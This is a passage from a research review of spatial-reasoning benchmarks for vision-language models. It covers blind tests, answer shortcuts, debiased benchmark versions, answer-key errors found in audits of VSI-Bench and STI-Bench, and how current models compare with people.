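A low score can mean that a model never extracted the information from the image, or that it extracted the information but failed to use it. To distinguish these cases, the researchers trained a probe, a small model that predicts a fact from another model's internal features. They used the image features that Qwen3.5-27B passes to its language model. The probe recovered all the counts for 65.0% of objects, compared with 3.0% for the untrained model's own answers.

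The comparison is somewhat unfair because the probe was trained on 800 examples and the model was not. A fairer comparison is with the version of the model that was trained on the same 800 examples with its image-processing part fixed, which reached 68.6%. The two results are strong evidence that the image features contain the counts and that the language model does not use them well, but they do not show where in that model the problem is.

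#### Taking the pictures away

The researchers also retested three models without the images. On some tasks, the models kept much of their score by giving the same answer every time. All three answered "3" to every question about the number of visible floors and scored 43%. All three gave the same answer to every item in a yes/no task about connected colors and scored 51%, compared with only 53.0% to 61.4% with the images.

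Models can still guess correctly when the question asks for a number. GLM-4.6V-Flash, a small open model, scored 22.2% on counting the total number of blocks when it was given the images. Without them, it always answered "10" and scored 34.0%, because the objects had only 10 to 15 blocks and ten was a common total. The full color counts were much harder to guess, and all three models scored zero on them without images.

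The researchers also made a deliberately flawed multiple-choice version of the question about the total number of blocks. It listed five numbers in order of size, and the correct one was always third. With the images, the 12 open models' accuracy was on average 39.0 percentage points higher on this version than when they had to write the number. Qwen3.5-27B went from 39.8% to 91.8%. Gemma4-31B scored 78.0% on the multiple-choice version with the images and 100% without them, because without the images it always chose the third option.

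## Can the questions be answered without looking?

On some BedBench tasks, models kept much of their score when researchers removed the pictures, a check called a blind test. If accuracy barely falls without the image or video, a high score is weak evidence that a model can see where things are.

Scores on spatial benchmarks vary widely when the images are withheld. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Spatial Relations?* (2025) reports that people who answered 500 questions from its benchmark, SpatialMQA, without the images got 24.40% right, about the same as guessing. In *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 58.8% with the images and 53.8% without them. Guessing would have scored about 37%, so the models kept roughly three quarters of their margin over chance when they had only the text. The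 two results are not directly comparable, because the first test used people and the second used models, which may pick up cues in the text that a person would miss.

### Three kinds of shortcut

A model can often answer without the image or video because it has learned how large things usually are, because some answers are much more common than others, or because the correct answer can be guessed from the options.

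*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm on their longest side, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm. A model that answers "90 cm" for every dishwasher will usually be within 5% and get full marks under mean relative accuracy (MRA). Ceiling lights are much harder to guess, with an average of 71.8 cm and a standard deviation of 55.8 cm. Brown and colleagues built a simple program that learned typical sizes from the answers to other VSI-Bench questions. It scored 61.4% on object size without any video, while people who watched the videos scored 60.4% on a sample.

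In VSI-Bench, the answer to 53% of the counting questions is "2", partly because the builders left out objects that appear only once. *ReVSI* reports that always answering "2" scores 62%. The score is higher than 53% because MRA gives 0.4 credit for answering "2" when the true count is 3. GPT-5.2 (57.1%) and Gemini 3 Pro (45.3%) both scored lower than 62% on the same questions.

The same problem affects CV-Bench, a benchmark of questions about single images. Some of its questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that included them, and bookcases in none of their 42.

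A model can sometimes guess the answer from the options, even when no answer is especially common. Sun and colleagues found that in 1,129 STI-Bench questions with single numbers as options, picking the middle number was right 46.9% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. This happens when benchmark builders place wrong options on both sides of the right one. If the correct distance is 5 metres and the wrong options are 3, 4, 6 and 7, the middle number is correct. In 81 questions about orientation in driving videos, the correct value was always the smallest.

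This kind of clue is hard to remove. In an early revision of 185 orientation questions, Sun and colleagues placed the wrong options 7.5° and 15° to either side of the correct angle, so always picking the middle number gave the right answer 96.8% of the time. They then used irregular gaps and varied whether the correct angle was low, middle or high among the options, which reduced that rate to 20.0%. These tests show that the shortcuts existed, but not that any video model used them.

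### When the picture makes things worse

Some models have scored higher without the image than with it. *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2024) introduced SpatialEval, a benchmark in which each problem comes as a picture and as text. In one task, the picture shows a five-by-five grid of animals, and the text lists the same animals row by row. A model might have to count the rabbits or name the animal in the top left corner.

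LLaVA-1.6-34B, an open model, scored 39.0% on the grid task when it received both the picture and the text, and 59.1% when it received only the text. Some models also did better when random noise replaced the picture. Unlike in an ordinary blind test, the text contained everything needed to answer, so these results suggest that the picture distracted the models, not that they were guessing from typical sizes or common answers. Not all models had this weakness, since GPT-4o scored 98.9% on the grid task when it received both.

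Wang and colleagues also found that VLMs often beat the language models they were built from when both received only text. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) reports a similar result on a newer text-only benchmark, where Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.10% and Qwen3-8B, the corresponding language model, scored 37.91%. Training on images seems to make a model better at text-only tasks. A blind test should therefore use the VLM itself, because the original language model may give too low a baseline.

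### Training on the test set

A blind test measures what a model can already answer without looking. It can miss patterns that a model could learn from similar questions, such as how often the answer is "2". To find these patterns, Brown and colleagues developed the Test-set Stress-Test, which works as follows:

1. Split the benchmark's questions at random into five equal parts.
2. Train a language model on the questions, options and answers in four of the parts, without any images or video.
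3. Have the trained model answer the fifth part, whose answers it has not seen.
4. Start again with the original model and hold out a different part, until every question has been held out once.
5. Average the scores on the held-out questions to get a score for the whole benchmark.

Each question also gets its own bias score. For multiple choice, this is the probability that the trained model gives to the correct option. For a numeric question, it is the MRA of the model's answer. A multiple-choice question with a bias score of 0.9 probably does not require the picture.

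The researchers compared the scores of Qwen2-7B, a small language model, before and after this training. The difference helps separate patterns in the benchmark from facts the model had already learned.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, numeric | 24.0% | 46.0% | +21.9 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5% | 39.1% | +13.6 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% | +13.1 |
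| MMStar | 24.2% | 29.5% | +5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2% | 33.4% | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2% | 33.6% | −0.7 |

The gains were largest on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, where most questions come from templates. MMStar's builders, by contrast, chose questions that require the image. Before training, the model scored about the same on MMStar as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so an ordinary blind test would not have distinguished the two benchmarks. Training raised the model's score on VSI-Bench by more than twice as much as on MMStar.

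GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, without seeing the images. Training on the test set did not help Qwen2-7B, so the blind answers seem to come mostly from general knowledge.

The stress test trains on the benchmark's own answers, which a model under evaluation should never see, but a model can learn the same patterns from other questions made in the same way. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, on 10,000 questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but different rooms. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 without it. A developer who looked only at the score with video could easily mistake much of this gain for better spatial understanding.

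Scores are more reliable for whole benchmarks than for individual questions. Keeping all the questions about a scene in the same part of the data reduced the overall gain on VSI-Bench only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. But replacing Qwen2-7B with a Llama model changed about 40% of the list of the 1,000 most biased questions. A high bias score is therefore a good reason to check a question, but not to delete it automatically.

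### Removing questions that are easy to guess

Brown and colleagues also made a smaller version of VSI-Bench, called VSI-Bench-Debiased. They wrote separate filters for each type of question, based on patterns in the answers. For example, one filter used how close an object's size was to the average for its kind. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%.

| Model | Original, with video | Original, blind | Debiased, with video | Debiased, blind |
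|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 36.7% | 25.9% | 31.3% | 20.3% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, trained on similar questions | 57.1% | 44.7% | 48.7% | 32.0% |
| Cambrian-S, trained for spatial tasks | 66.1% | 46.9% | 58.3% | 32.3% |
| InternVL3-9B | 43.6% | 32.5% | 41.5% | 28.2% |

Blind scores should fall because the filters targeted questions that are easy to guess, so the gap between scores with and without video is more informative. Filtering widened this gap from 12.4 to 16.7 points for the trained LLaVA-Video and from 19.2 to 26.0 for Cambrian-S. Removing the same share of questions at random left the gaps almost unchanged, at 12.4 and 19.4 points. For the other five models tested, the gap changed by −0.5 to +2.2 points, so filtering affected the gap most for the two models with the highest blind scores.

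The debiased version still has shortcuts, since the trained LLaVA-Video scores 32.0% on it without the video. It also has a different mix of questions, because the filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. A change in a model's average score between the two versions can partly reflect this new mix, which is one reason Brown and colleagues released the set as a separate benchmark instead of a replacement.

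### Counting objects that are not there

Another way to test whether a model is looking is to change the video so that the usual answer becomes wrong. For 997 counting questions, *ReVSI* removed every frame that showed the object to be counted. For a question about chairs, the model received 16 frames of the room with no chairs in them, so the correct answer was zero. A second version repeated one of these frames 16 times, and in a third, every frame was black.

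| | Black video | One frame repeated | Object removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 89.6% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 85.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 92.7% | 50.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1.2% | 45.0% | 9.1% |
| Cambrian-S-7B | 0% | 2.8% | 1.1% |

The black video helps separate errors caused by a video's content from errors caused by a default answer. GPT-5.2 almost always answered zero to the black video, so most of its mistakes with the object removed depended on what was in the other frames. It may have mistaken a different object for the one in the question, or inferred from the furniture that the object must be there. InternVL3.5 consistently answered "2" to the black video, which is also the most common answer in VSI-Bench.

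Training for spatial tasks seems to have made this problem worse. With the object removed, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered zero for 55.8% of the questions, while VST-7B, a version trained on spatial questions, did so for only 1.1%. On ordinary counting questions, the same training raised the score on VSI-Bench from 36.8% to 72.0% but lowered it on *ReVSI* from 36.9% to 35.4%. *ReVSI* has corrected answers as well as more balanced counts, so bias may not explain the whole difference. Even on *ReVSI*, always giving the most common count would score 52.2%.

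Most of the specialized models were trained on data made with VSI-Bench's methods. VSI-Bench's counting questions always have an answer of at least two, so the training data may have included few or no examples where the answer was zero.

The researchers also used black videos to test estimates of object size. InternVL3.5-8B scored 65.0% with the real videos and 50.3% with the black ones, although it was instructed to rely on visual evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 65.3% to 0.7%, so it did not offer typical sizes when it could see nothing, but it may still have used them to interpret the real videos.

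#### Does the question mislead the model?

These tests may be unfair because a question like "How many chairs are in the scene?" presupposes that there are some chairs. The prompt also describes the input as frames of a video, so a model could reasonably assume that the chairs were in a part it did not receive. It has to answer with a number, so it cannot say that no chairs are visible.

This objection is stronger for size than for counting, because zero is a sensible count for a black video, but no length is correct for a bed that isn't shown. An answer of "2 metres" may be a best guess under the instructions rather than a claim that the video shows a bed.

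The wording does not explain all the counting results. People always answered zero, and Qwen3-VL did the same for the black video. The large drop from Qwen2.5-VL to VST-7B suggests that training, as well as wording, affects how readily a model answers as if an object were present. A version of the test that allowed "not visible" as an answer would help distinguish errors caused by misleading wording from errors caused by ignoring the video.

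### Is prior knowledge always a shortcut?

Knowledge of typical sizes is a normal part of estimating from pictures, and a model that ignored it would usually be less accurate.

The weighted average used in a Kalman filter shows how much a model should rely on typical sizes. Beds in VSI-Bench average 216 cm, with a standard deviation of 17 cm. Suppose a model judges from the video that a bed is 250 cm long, with a typical error of 30 cm. The visual estimate should get a weight of 17² / (17² + 30²), or about 0.24, giving a combined estimate of about 224 cm. Ceiling lights vary much more in size, so a visual estimate with the same error would get a weight of about 0.78.

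A good model should therefore rely heavily on prior knowledge for beds and much less for ceiling lights. But benchmark questions about ordinary beds cannot show whether the model used the visual input. Unusually short or long beds test this better, but a benchmark made up mostly of unusual objects would understate the model's accuracy in an ordinary home.

Some improvements also remain after the easy-to-guess questions are removed. The LLaVA-Video model that gained 20.4 points on VSI-Bench from training still gained 17.4 on the debiased version. However, its blind score on that version rose by 11.7 points, so some of the 17.4-point gain may come from shortcuts.

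*SpatialDuet* (Tran Thanh, 2026) combined two existing spatial models without further training. The system scored 6.87 points higher than one of them, Cambrian-S-3B, on half of VSI-Bench, and 6.74 points higher on the debiased questions from that half. This is good evidence that the improvement did not depend on the questions that Brown and colleagues removed. It is weaker evidence that the system sees better, because about half of the gain on the debiased questions came from estimates of room size. Tran Thanh had used answers from the other half of the benchmark to rescale those estimates, correcting Cambrian-S's tendency to overestimate floor area by about 20%.

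*Ouroboros-Spatial* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2026) tried to remove shortcuts from the training data instead. A model wrote questions about scanned rooms, and programs calculated the answers from the 3D data. The model then filtered out questions it classified as answerable without the video, such as how many bathtubs are in a room. After training on 25,600 of the remaining questions, the smaller of two models scored 62.7% on VSI-Bench and 56.4% on the debiased version, while the larger scored 63.3% and 57.0%.

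Before training, the two models scored 52.8% and 56.5% on the original benchmark. Zhao and colleagues present the small drop on the debiased version as evidence of real spatial understanding, but their main results omit the untrained models' debiased scores, so it is unclear how much of the gain remained on that version. On five other spatial benchmarks, the average gains were 1.5 and 1.3 points, compared with 9.9 and 6.8 on VSI-Bench. The training seems to have improved some general spatial skills, but most of its benefit was specific to questions like those in VSI-Bench.

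## Are the answer keys correct?

A model can also lose points because the reference answer is wrong. Video benchmarks such as VSI-Bench calculate their answers from labeled 3D scans. To make a scan, someone films a room, often with a depth camera, and software combines the frames into a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. Annotators then label the objects in the mesh. A mistake in the scan or the labels can make a correct answer count as wrong.

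| Fault | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | The scan has a hole where a chair stands | The count is too low |
| Wrong label | An annotator takes a badly scanned armchair for a sofa | Questions about the sofa have wrong answers |
| Bad size | Stray points stretch the box around a door | The door is 3 metres tall |
| Unclear boundary | A reading area opens onto the rest of a library | The floor area depends on where the room ends |
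| Wrong coordinates | The program uses a position from one map on another | The object is metres from its true place |
| Wrong time | The program takes the camera's position from another moment | Distances from the camera are wrong |

### What was wrong in VSI-Bench?

*ReVSI* checked every question in VSI-Bench's counting, object size and room size tasks by hand. Some counts were wrong, and others had no clear answer because it was uncertain what to count as one object, as with shoes. Some doors and windows had physically implausible heights. VSI-Bench measures an object by fitting the smallest possible box, at any angle, around its scanned points, so a few stray points can tilt the box and change its dimensions.

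VSI-Bench calculated room areas with an algorithm that draws an outline around the scanned points, which gives a wrong area when the scan is noisy or incomplete. In open spaces such as libraries, it was also unclear where the room ended. The counting questions referred to objects "in this room", but the key often included objects from every room shown in the video.

Yang and colleagues had reviewers answer VSI-Bench's questions before its release, but these errors remained. Checking the other tasks the same way would have cost too much, so their error rates are unknown.

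*ReVSI* then labeled 381 scenes from five collections of scans, starting from the existing labels. It removed wrong labels, adjusted the boxes and added missing objects. Where part of an object was missing from the scan, it used the video to estimate the object's full size. For room areas, it marked the corners of the floor by hand and left out scenes without a clear boundary. The result has 5,365 objects with 504 different labels, compared with 3,185 objects and 65 labels in VSI-Bench.

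### When the frames don't show the answer

An answer key that is correct for the whole video can be wrong for the frames a model receives. Suppose a room has four chairs, but the model's 16 input frames show only three. A model that counts perfectly answers "three" and gets half credit under mean relative accuracy (MRA). If the question is about a lamp that appears in none of the frames, the model can only guess.

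*ReVSI* reports the share of VSI-Bench questions that remained answerable, with the same correct answer, when a model received evenly spaced frames from the video (see table). The researchers assumed that the answer key was correct for the full video.

| VSI-Bench task | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object count | 77% | 88% | 94% |
| Absolute distance | 77% | 92% | 97% |
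| Object size | 86% | 96% | 98% |
| Relative distance | 54% | 80% | 92% |
| Relative direction | 70% | 90% | 96% |
| Appearance order | 28% | 48% | 70% |
| All six tasks | 67% | 84% | 92% |

Relative-distance questions are affected more than absolute-distance questions because each names five objects instead of two, and all of them have to be visible. For appearance-order questions, the key can be wrong even when all the objects are visible, because two objects that come into view a second apart can first appear in the same sampled frame, which leaves no order to report. At 32 frames, all the objects were visible for 391 of the 618 appearance-order questions, but the key was correct for only 296.

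*ReVSI* therefore has separate questions and answers for 16, 32 and 64 frames and for the full video. An object counts as visible if it covers more than 5% of at least one frame, and the researchers judged smaller objects by eye. They dropped appearance-order questions from every version. They also left room-size and route-planning questions out of the 16-frame version because 16 frames rarely show enough of the scene. For single-room videos like these, they recommend at least 64 frames.

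More frames can still help when every question is answerable. On *ReVSI*'s absolute distance questions, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 49.1% with 16 frames, 58.3% with 32 and 65.0% with 64, though the three versions do not have exactly the same questions.

### How much did the scores change?

Of the five models in the table below, Cambrian-S-7B had the highest published average on VSI-Bench and the lowest average on *ReVSI*. The table gives two averages for each benchmark.

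| Model | VSI-Bench, published | VSI-Bench, seven shared tasks | ReVSI, all questions | ReVSI, original question types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.5% | 57.2% | 60.9% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.2% | 47.4% | 50.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.8% | 61.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 60.8% | 60.8% | 54.1% | 61.7% |
| Cambrian-S-7B | 67.5% | 65.7% | 49.1% | 60.8% |

The second column is the mean of the seven task scores that *ReVSI* prints for VSI-Bench. It differs from the published averages for three models, perhaps because those also include the appearance-order task. The two commercial models, Gemini and GPT-5.2, answered only small samples of each benchmark (1,093 questions for *ReVSI*), so their scores are less certain.

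*ReVSI* added new types of question as well as correcting the answer key, so the correction may not explain all of the drop from 67.5% to 49.1%. VSI-Bench has questions about which object is closest, and *ReVSI* adds questions about which is farthest. It also adds questions in which the observer faces away from an object, questions about the combined number of two kinds of object, and questions about the main room alone. The last column leaves out these new types, using the paper's separate scores for each type. Without them, Qwen3-VL-32B scores about the same on both benchmarks, and the drop for Cambrian-S shrinks from 16.6 points to 4.9 over the seven shared tasks.

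The distance and direction scores show the difference most clearly.

| Question | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-VL-32B | Cambrian-S-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest object, VSI-Bench | 70.0% | 55.6% | 71.1% |
| Closest object, ReVSI | 73.0% | 68.2% | 67.4% |
| Farthest object, ReVSI | 63.2% | 39.3% | 6.7% |
| Direction when facing an object, VSI-Bench | 60.8% | 59.1% | 76.2% |
| Direction when facing an object, ReVSI | 55.7% | 50.0% | 77.0% |
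| Direction when facing away, ReVSI | 56.4% | 17.9% | 20.0% |

Random guessing would score about 24% on the distance questions, so Cambrian-S, which scored 6.7%, seems to have often named a near object when asked for the farthest. Its score on the original question types barely changed, even with corrected answers. These results are good evidence that it had learned VSI-Bench's questions better than the spatial relations behind them, but we can't infer much from them about how many of the old answers were wrong.

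The object-size questions give better evidence that errors in the answer key affected scores. *ReVSI* made these questions harder to guess, and the most-frequent-answer baseline fell from 29.9% to 17.4%. But GPT-5.2's score rose from 64.6% to 73.9% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 73.0% to 79.3%, most likely because VSI-Bench had marked some of their good estimates as wrong. Cambrian-S's score fell from 74.9% to 65.5%, possibly because models trained on data like VSI-Bench's learned some of its errors as well as its typical object sizes.

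A model's results on individual tasks can change even when its average stays the same. On the original question types, Qwen3-VL-32B lost 11.6 points on counting and gained 8.0 on absolute distance, where the switch to longer distances made MRA more lenient.

### A table 9 metres from its true position

STI-Bench takes its answers from data on rooms (ScanNet), driving (the Waymo Open Dataset) and objects on desks (Omni6DPose). In September 2026, Sun and colleagues published ReSTI, an audit in which they traced each of the benchmark's 2,064 items back to that data.

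| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| Kept the original answer value | 652 |
| Corrected the value | 547 |
| Calculated a new value after stating a definition | 583 |
| Excluded the item | 282 |

The 583 recalculated items can't all be counted as errors, because many of the original questions left the definition so unclear that nobody could tell whether the old value was right. Most exclusions (182) were items whose description fitted several objects or none.

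One of the largest errors concerns a white table in a ScanNet room. The question is where the table is relative to the camera 4 seconds into the video. ScanNet stores the camera's position in the coordinates of the raw scan, but it stores the labeled objects in a second coordinate system, rotated and shifted to line up with the room. A program has to convert the table's position back to the raw coordinates before comparing the two positions.

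For example, suppose the aligned map is the raw scan turned 90° anticlockwise. A table at (1, −4) in the raw scan is then at (4, 1) on the aligned map. If the camera is at (1, −6) in the raw scan and faces along the positive y-axis, the table is 2 metres straight ahead. A program that skips the conversion treats (4, 1) as a raw position and puts the table 3 metres to the right and 7 metres ahead.

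STI-Bench's answers fit this mistake. The correct calculation is

c_camera = P⁻¹ A⁻¹ c_map

where c_map is the object's center on the aligned map, A⁻¹ converts it to the raw scan, and P⁻¹ converts that to the camera's view. The published values match a calculation without A⁻¹.

| Position of the table relative to the camera | Right | Down | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| STI-Bench | 8.53 m | 1.36 m | −2.12 m |
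| ReSTI | 1.26 m | −0.29 m | 3.19 m |

The two points are √(7.27² + 1.65² + 5.31²) ≈ 9.15 metres apart. STI-Bench's answer puts the table more than 2 metres behind the camera, although the table is visible in the frame. When Sun and colleagues reversed the faulty calculation, they got a point 4 millimetres from the table's coordinates on the aligned map, which is strong evidence for their explanation. Across the ScanNet items of this kind, the published centers were typically 2.61 metres from the nearest real object.

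Other errors were just as systematic:

- **Camera rotation.** ScanNet's third axis points up, but STI-Bench measured how far the camera had turned in a vertical plane, so tilting the camera changed the answer. In one video, the published turn was −162.97° and the horizontal turn was +146.81°.
- **Timestamps.** In the driving videos, 90 of the 121 camera poses that the audit kept came from the wrong moment. Using the right one moved the camera by a median of 0.77 metres and by up to 31.6 metres.
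- **Average speed.** For 115 ScanNet items, STI-Bench divided the displacement by the time instead of using the path length, which gives too low a speed unless the path is straight. ReSTI kept this quantity but named it in the question, and 37 of the values still needed correcting.

The options also contained mistakes. STI-Bench stores a detailed answer as well as the letter of the correct option, and the two disagreed in 1,014 items. In one, the detailed answer was 8.03° and option B was 8°, but the key gave option C, which was 0°. Not all the disagreements are this serious. In 526 items, they involve coarser rounding or answers in formats that don't match. Another 315 items have multi-part answers about boxes and camera poses, and the remaining 173 have single-number answers that differ by more than rounding can explain.

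### Three checks on one question

Sun and colleagues organized their audit around three requirements. The question must name one quantity, the source data must yield that quantity, and exactly one option must match it. If an item asks "How far is the camera from the chair?" and gives five distances, for example, the source data must yield the distance from the camera to the chair, and only one of the five options can match it.

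1. **Does the question name one quantity?** There may be two chairs, the camera moves, and the distance could be to the chair's center or its nearest edge. A better version is "At 4 seconds, how many metres is the camera from the center of the red chair?" In STI-Bench, 287 questions about camera pose did not say which moment they meant, and 110 questions about motion could refer to either of two subjects.
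2. **Does the source yield it?** Suppose that, after conversion to the same coordinates, the camera at 4 seconds is at (0, 0, 1.5) and the center of the red chair is at (2, 3, 0.5). The distance is √(2² + 3² + 1²) ≈ 3.7 metres. If the chair has no label in the scan, the item has to go.
3. **Does exactly one option match?** With options of 3.1, 3.7, 4.2, 5.0 and 5.9 metres, the key should point to 3.7. Adding "3.70" as another option would make two answers correct, a fault that ReSTI found in 25 items. Another 32 had options that were exactly the same. The correct value's rank among the options should also vary from item to item.

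An item can pass all three checks and still be wrong about the real room. The audit tested whether STI-Bench had used its sources properly but, unlike *ReVSI*, did not relabel the scans. If ScanNet puts a chair in the wrong place, ReSTI has the same error.

The audit did not rescore any models. In October 2026, *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers, tested Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking on 775 of the repaired questions. The model scored 21.3% from the video, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, and 77.3% when it also received the true object positions and camera path as text. Most of the questions can therefore be answered from the source data. But this text comes from the same labels as the answer key, so the higher score does not show that the labels are right. The researchers did not publish the model's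 score on the original versions of these questions, so the effect of the repairs on scores is still unknown.

A model can misunderstand even a clear question. *ReVSI*'s absolute distance questions ask for the gap between the closest points of two objects. The same model scored only 58.4% on them when given the true positions, and in almost all of its failures it measured from center to center.

### Reviewing every question

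Some benchmark builders now have people check each answer before release. For *SpaceCast-Bench*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) had ten annotators review a set of questions about how a room would look after a change. At least two people answered each question from the same pictures a model would get, without knowing the program's answer or each other's. A third person settled disagreements.

The two reviewers agreed with each other on 98.9% of the single-answer questions. The whole process led to 157 corrected answers, 143 rewritten questions and 36 removals, with 38 questions both corrected and rewritten. These changes affected about 8% of the 3,898 questions reviewed. The reviewers disagreed on fewer than 80 questions, so at least half of the 157 corrections probably came from cases where they agreed on an answer that differed from the program's. If they had seen the program's answer first,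 they might have accepted it.

The error rate can be much higher when the source is less precise. Yu and colleagues generated the MindEdit-Bench questions from phone photographs, using software to estimate depth. Of 1,172 candidate questions, annotators passed 64.7%, corrected the answers to 20.9% and rejected 14.4% because it was unclear which object the question referred to.

The main drawback of double review is the time it takes annotators. For *TimeBlind* (2026), a video benchmark, two annotators each spent 2 to 3 minutes checking every item, for a total of 62.2 hours. At the same pace, the roughly 7,800 initial ratings for SpaceCast-Bench would take 260 to 390 hours.

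It takes less work to review a sample and fix the rules that produced any errors. In each round, *PinpointQA* (2026) reviewed about 100 questions from 10 to 15 scenes, then revised its rules and templates. This works well for common faults. A random sample of 100 answers will almost certainly include examples of a fault that affects 10% of all answers, but has only about a 39% chance of including any if the fault affects 0.5%.

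Reviewers also need a way to see the error. People can easily tell that a lamp is on the wrong side of a bed, but they cannot reliably judge whether a room is 20 or 24 square metres. Drawing the calculated box on the video frame would have exposed the misplaced table immediately. Li and colleagues reduced the need for precision by asking for one of four distance ranges and leaving out pairs of objects whose distance apart was within 10 cm of a boundary between ranges. A 5 cm scanning error then cannot change the answer. They warn that scanning errors can still affect questions about which objects are hidden or attached to each other.

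Checking matters most when builders keep the questions that models get wrong, because a wrong answer key can cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Guo (2026) measured this in *Hard or Mislabeled?* using ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs that people have relabeled twice. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong, compared with 61% for the images that every model in one group of 66 got wrong. ImageNet tests object recognition, so these percentages may not carry over to spatial questions. The same risk applies to Video-Index, though, because its builders filtered it in a similar way before checking the answers.

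## How close are current models to human performance?

GPT-6 Astra beat human volunteers on the hard video questions of Video-Index, and a Gemini model has tied people at drawing floor plans. But people lead by 40 points or more on other tests from around the same time, including Same Space or Not and BedBench. These results only partly support a claim by Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, who wrote in September 2026 that people used to be far ahead of computers in spatial reasoning but that the company's Astra model had closed the gap, according to IT之家's *OpenAI应用研究主管谈空间推理，称Astra已补上人类少数优势* (2026).

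### GPT-5 against people in 2025

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because prompts and scoring rules differ. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran eight benchmarks under one protocol, EASI. One of the eight, MMSI-Bench, has 1,000 questions about some 2,000 images, and many of the questions require relating one viewpoint to another. MindCube tests only that skill. It has about 21,000 questions, but 18,000 are of one kind, so the paper used MindCube-Tiny, a more balanced set of 1,050.

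The table gives scores from October 2025, corrected for chance, with 100 as a perfect score. GPT-5 had the highest average of any model tested.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| CoreCognition | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| SITE | 61.5 | 67.5 |
| OmniSpatial | 44.4 | 90.2 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice only | 36.3 | 95.1 |
| MindCube-Tiny | 35.4 | 91.9 |
| SpatialViz-Bench | 34.8 | 76.6 |
| STARE | 33.5 | 94.6 |
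| MMSI-Bench | 20.1 | 96.3 |
| Average | 43.1 | 86.4 |

The close results on SITE and CoreCognition need some caution. People scored much lower on SITE than on most of the other benchmarks. CoreCognition includes non-spatial tasks, and models already matched people on several of them.

GPT-5 was near human level at estimating sizes and at judging simple relations within one picture. It trailed humans most on questions that required reasoning from another viewpoint, by up to 80 points on some MMSI-Bench tasks. It did worse than random guessing on two kinds of question, including one about rotating 3D objects.

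The size of the gap also depends on which questions are included and whether scores are corrected for chance. Under VSI-Bench's own scoring rules, GPT-5 scored 55.0%, 24 points below people's 79.2%. The gap in the table is 59 points because the table leaves out the numeric questions, where the gap is smaller, and corrects the remaining scores for chance, which widens the differences.

### How much did the prompt matter?

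Cai and colleagues ran every benchmark twice, once with its original prompt and once with a standard prompt that told the model to reason step by step and mark its final answer with tags. SITE gives the cleanest comparison because the scoring stayed the same and its original prompt asked for a direct answer. All five open models scored 2.5 to 4.6 points lower with the standard prompt. The six commercial models' scores changed by −1.0 to +1.6 points.

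On MindCube-Tiny, the prompt changed which model came first. Converting the corrected scores back to ordinary accuracy gives these figures:

| Model | Original prompt | Standard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 63.6% | 58.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.6% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5 | 56.3% | 56.3% |

People scored 94.6%, so the prompt matters for ranking the models but explains little of their distance from people.

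### Progress on the same benchmarks

Later models have improved unevenly on these tests. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, 2026) reports that training on eight million spatial examples produced scores of 68.8% on VSI-Bench and 85.7% on MindCube, but only 43.3% on MMSI-Bench, where GPT-5 scored 41.8% and people scored 97.2%. Since training on spatial questions often helps most with similar questions, the MMSI-Bench score may be the better guide to general ability.

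In June 2026, the best MMSI-Bench score listed on Wizwand's *spatial understanding* page was 45.9%, for Gemini 3 Pro. That model dates from November 2025, so its score is little indication of how GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2 would perform. Newer tests better measure the performance of late-2026 models.

### Where has the gap closed?

Questions about simple spatial relations are now close to solved. Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* describes an 80-question test on which 9 of 16 models made no mistakes about relations such as containment. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, answering 75 of the 80 questions correctly (93.8%).

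Drawing a floor plan is harder because a model has to combine many views. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model draws plans of 50 apartments, each from about 20 photographs. By late October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 0.586, the same as people, on a scale where 0 is a random plan and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.5, one of the leading models when the test came out in May, scored 0.362.

Half of the score measures which rooms connect, calculated as the number of connections that appear in both plans divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose an apartment's hall leads to the kitchen, bedroom, bathroom and living room. If a model gets the first three right but draws the living room off the kitchen, the plans share three of five connections, which gives 0.6 for this part. The rest covers the number of doors per room (20%), how densely the rooms connect (10%), the number of rooms (10%),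 the number of doors (5%) and orientation (5%).

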